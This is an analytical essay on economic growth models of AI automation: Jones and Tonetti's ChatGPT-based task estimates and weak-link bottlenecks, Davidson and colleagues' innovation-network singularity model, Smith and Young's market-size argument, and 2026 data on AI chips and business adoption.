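To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. The estimated automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they did. If firms had automated nothing more after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost.

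Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For their forecasts they add the idea equation, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = -2$, and let a fixed share of output pay for research. New ideas make machines better, which leads firms to automate more tasks in both production and research, and higher output then pays for more ideas. They simulate this loop at two speeds:

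| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Outcome | Slow acceleration | Infinite income by about 2060 |

Growth explodes if the loop strength is above 1. In the second simulation the strength is 2.06, so the $B$ in the general growth rule is about 1.06. Under that rule alone, starting growth of 4.2% would lead to a singularity in 23 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, because the tasks that machines have not yet taken over are weak links that hold back output. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually falls to the rate at which people improve.

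In the private business simulation, the three possible endings (full automation, almost full automation and a permanent human share) look the same for about 75 years. We therefore can't determine from present growth rates whether some tasks will always need people.

That simulation is also close to the boundary. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives the loop a strength of 1 if machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they estimate the actual rate at 1.7%. Growth would take decades to speed up on either side of the boundary, but the long-run outcome depends on that gap, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in ChatGPT's answers.

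They also calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at all the thinking work that now earns a third of national income. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only about 19% (they print 18%). With an elasticity of 0.75, it would more than triple. The calculation holds everything else fixed, including where people work. The real gain should be larger, because the people who did this work could move to other tasks.

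Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks these bottlenecks are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's figures are preliminary and have changed between versions. Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth in 2040 for their fastest scenario, but the March version of their paper has 9.6%.

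In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that the risks of AI may arrive before most of the benefits, because growth cannot speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but damage to a single link can do great harm.

### Loops that reinforce each other

Davidson and colleagues reach a much earlier date in their 2026 paper on innovation networks. They model several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and a wider loop in which higher output pays for more research. A sector whose progress would slow down without the others can keep accelerating with their help.

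As an example with invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement through software research. On its own, this loop fades. Now suppose the same 1% also improves chips by 0.5%, and each 1% improvement in chips improves software by 0.5%. The route through chips adds 0.25%, which brings the total to 1.05%, just enough for growth to explode.

In their simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI, machines take over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

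This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's mathematics. In both papers, machines have to take over human tasks fast enough to outweigh the limits that the remaining tasks place on growth. The forecasts differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from the past 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues count their six years from the point when machines have taken over a whole field of research, which has not happened yet. Six years is also short compared with the time it takes to develop and build a new kind of chip factory. By Ord's argument, reaching infinity would require each round of developing and building such factories to be shorter than the last.

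### What became of Smith's and Young's market

Smith and Young thought productivity depended on the size of the market. In the newer models, firms sell whatever they produce, because people spend or invest all their income. Young could have accepted this for the economy as a whole, but his loop also needed elastic demand for individual goods.

In the newer models, Young's condition requires an elasticity of substitution above 1, and most of them assume a lower value. With an elasticity of 0.5, an industry that doubles its output while the rest of the economy doesn't grow sees its price fall to about a quarter of its earlier level, so it earns half as much as before. Its customers have money left over for other goods, but those are still hard to produce. Nordhaus's simulation uses an elasticity above 1, so it meets Young's condition.

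Young's link from larger markets to specialised equipment has mostly disappeared. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a larger economy funds more research only because research always gets the same share of output. Firms don't compare the cost of developing a machine with the sales they expect from it. Aghion and colleagues come closer in an appendix on competition. There, AI could slow or even end growth by making it easier for rivals to take an inventor's customers, which would discourage investment in research.

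Nordhaus, Aghion and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti also leave out foreign trade. They all model a single economy, so exports cannot speed up its growth and the cost of imports cannot limit it. This simplification is reasonable for the world as a whole, but less so for a country that has to import its chips.

The models mostly leave out the time firms need to reorganise. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker, with no cost for new buildings, training or failed attempts. Aghion and colleagues set the path of automation by assumption. American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and a similar delay would lengthen every round of the loop in which higher output pays for better machines. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates include such delays indirectly, because they are based on when firms automated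 tasks, not when automation first became possible.

Under full automation, capital's share of income rises to 100%, so wages no longer support demand. The equations still balance if owners of capital spend that income or governments redistribute it, but the models don't show which would happen or whether voters would accept it.

### Chips, customers and profits in late 2026

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's November study, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, finds even faster growth in the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold to date, though Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. Chip sales help fund the next generation of chips, which is one part of the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe.

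Sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but growth has since slowed and is now roughly exponential, so the figures do not show that this loop is getting stronger. They also do not show who is ultimately paying for the chips. The loop already runs through the market if AI companies buy chips with the money they earn from customers. If investors are paying in the hope of later sales, it does not yet, and they could interrupt it by losing confidence.

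One objection Davidson listed in 2021 was that no part of the economy was growing explosively. AI computing power now is, at about 150% a year. But in the weak-links models, one product can grow this fast without adding much to total output, because its price falls and other tasks hold the economy back.

Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

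These surveys clearly cover different kinds of company, since the share of McKinsey's respondents who report an effect on profit is larger than the share of companies in the Census Bureau's survey that use AI at all. Counting users also gives a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot the same weight as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Profit is a poor measure of productivity too, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers, as it did when Smith's pins got cheaper.

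We would expect slow adoption and flat profits if weak links or reorganisation were holding AI back, but we would expect much the same early in a faster takeoff, before firms had learned to hand over whole jobs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones about the medium term, while accepting that AI itself will keep improving rapidly. To test that forecast against the faster ones, economists would need regular measurements of how many tasks firms have handed over to AI. Jones and Tonetti had to get theirs from a chatbot.
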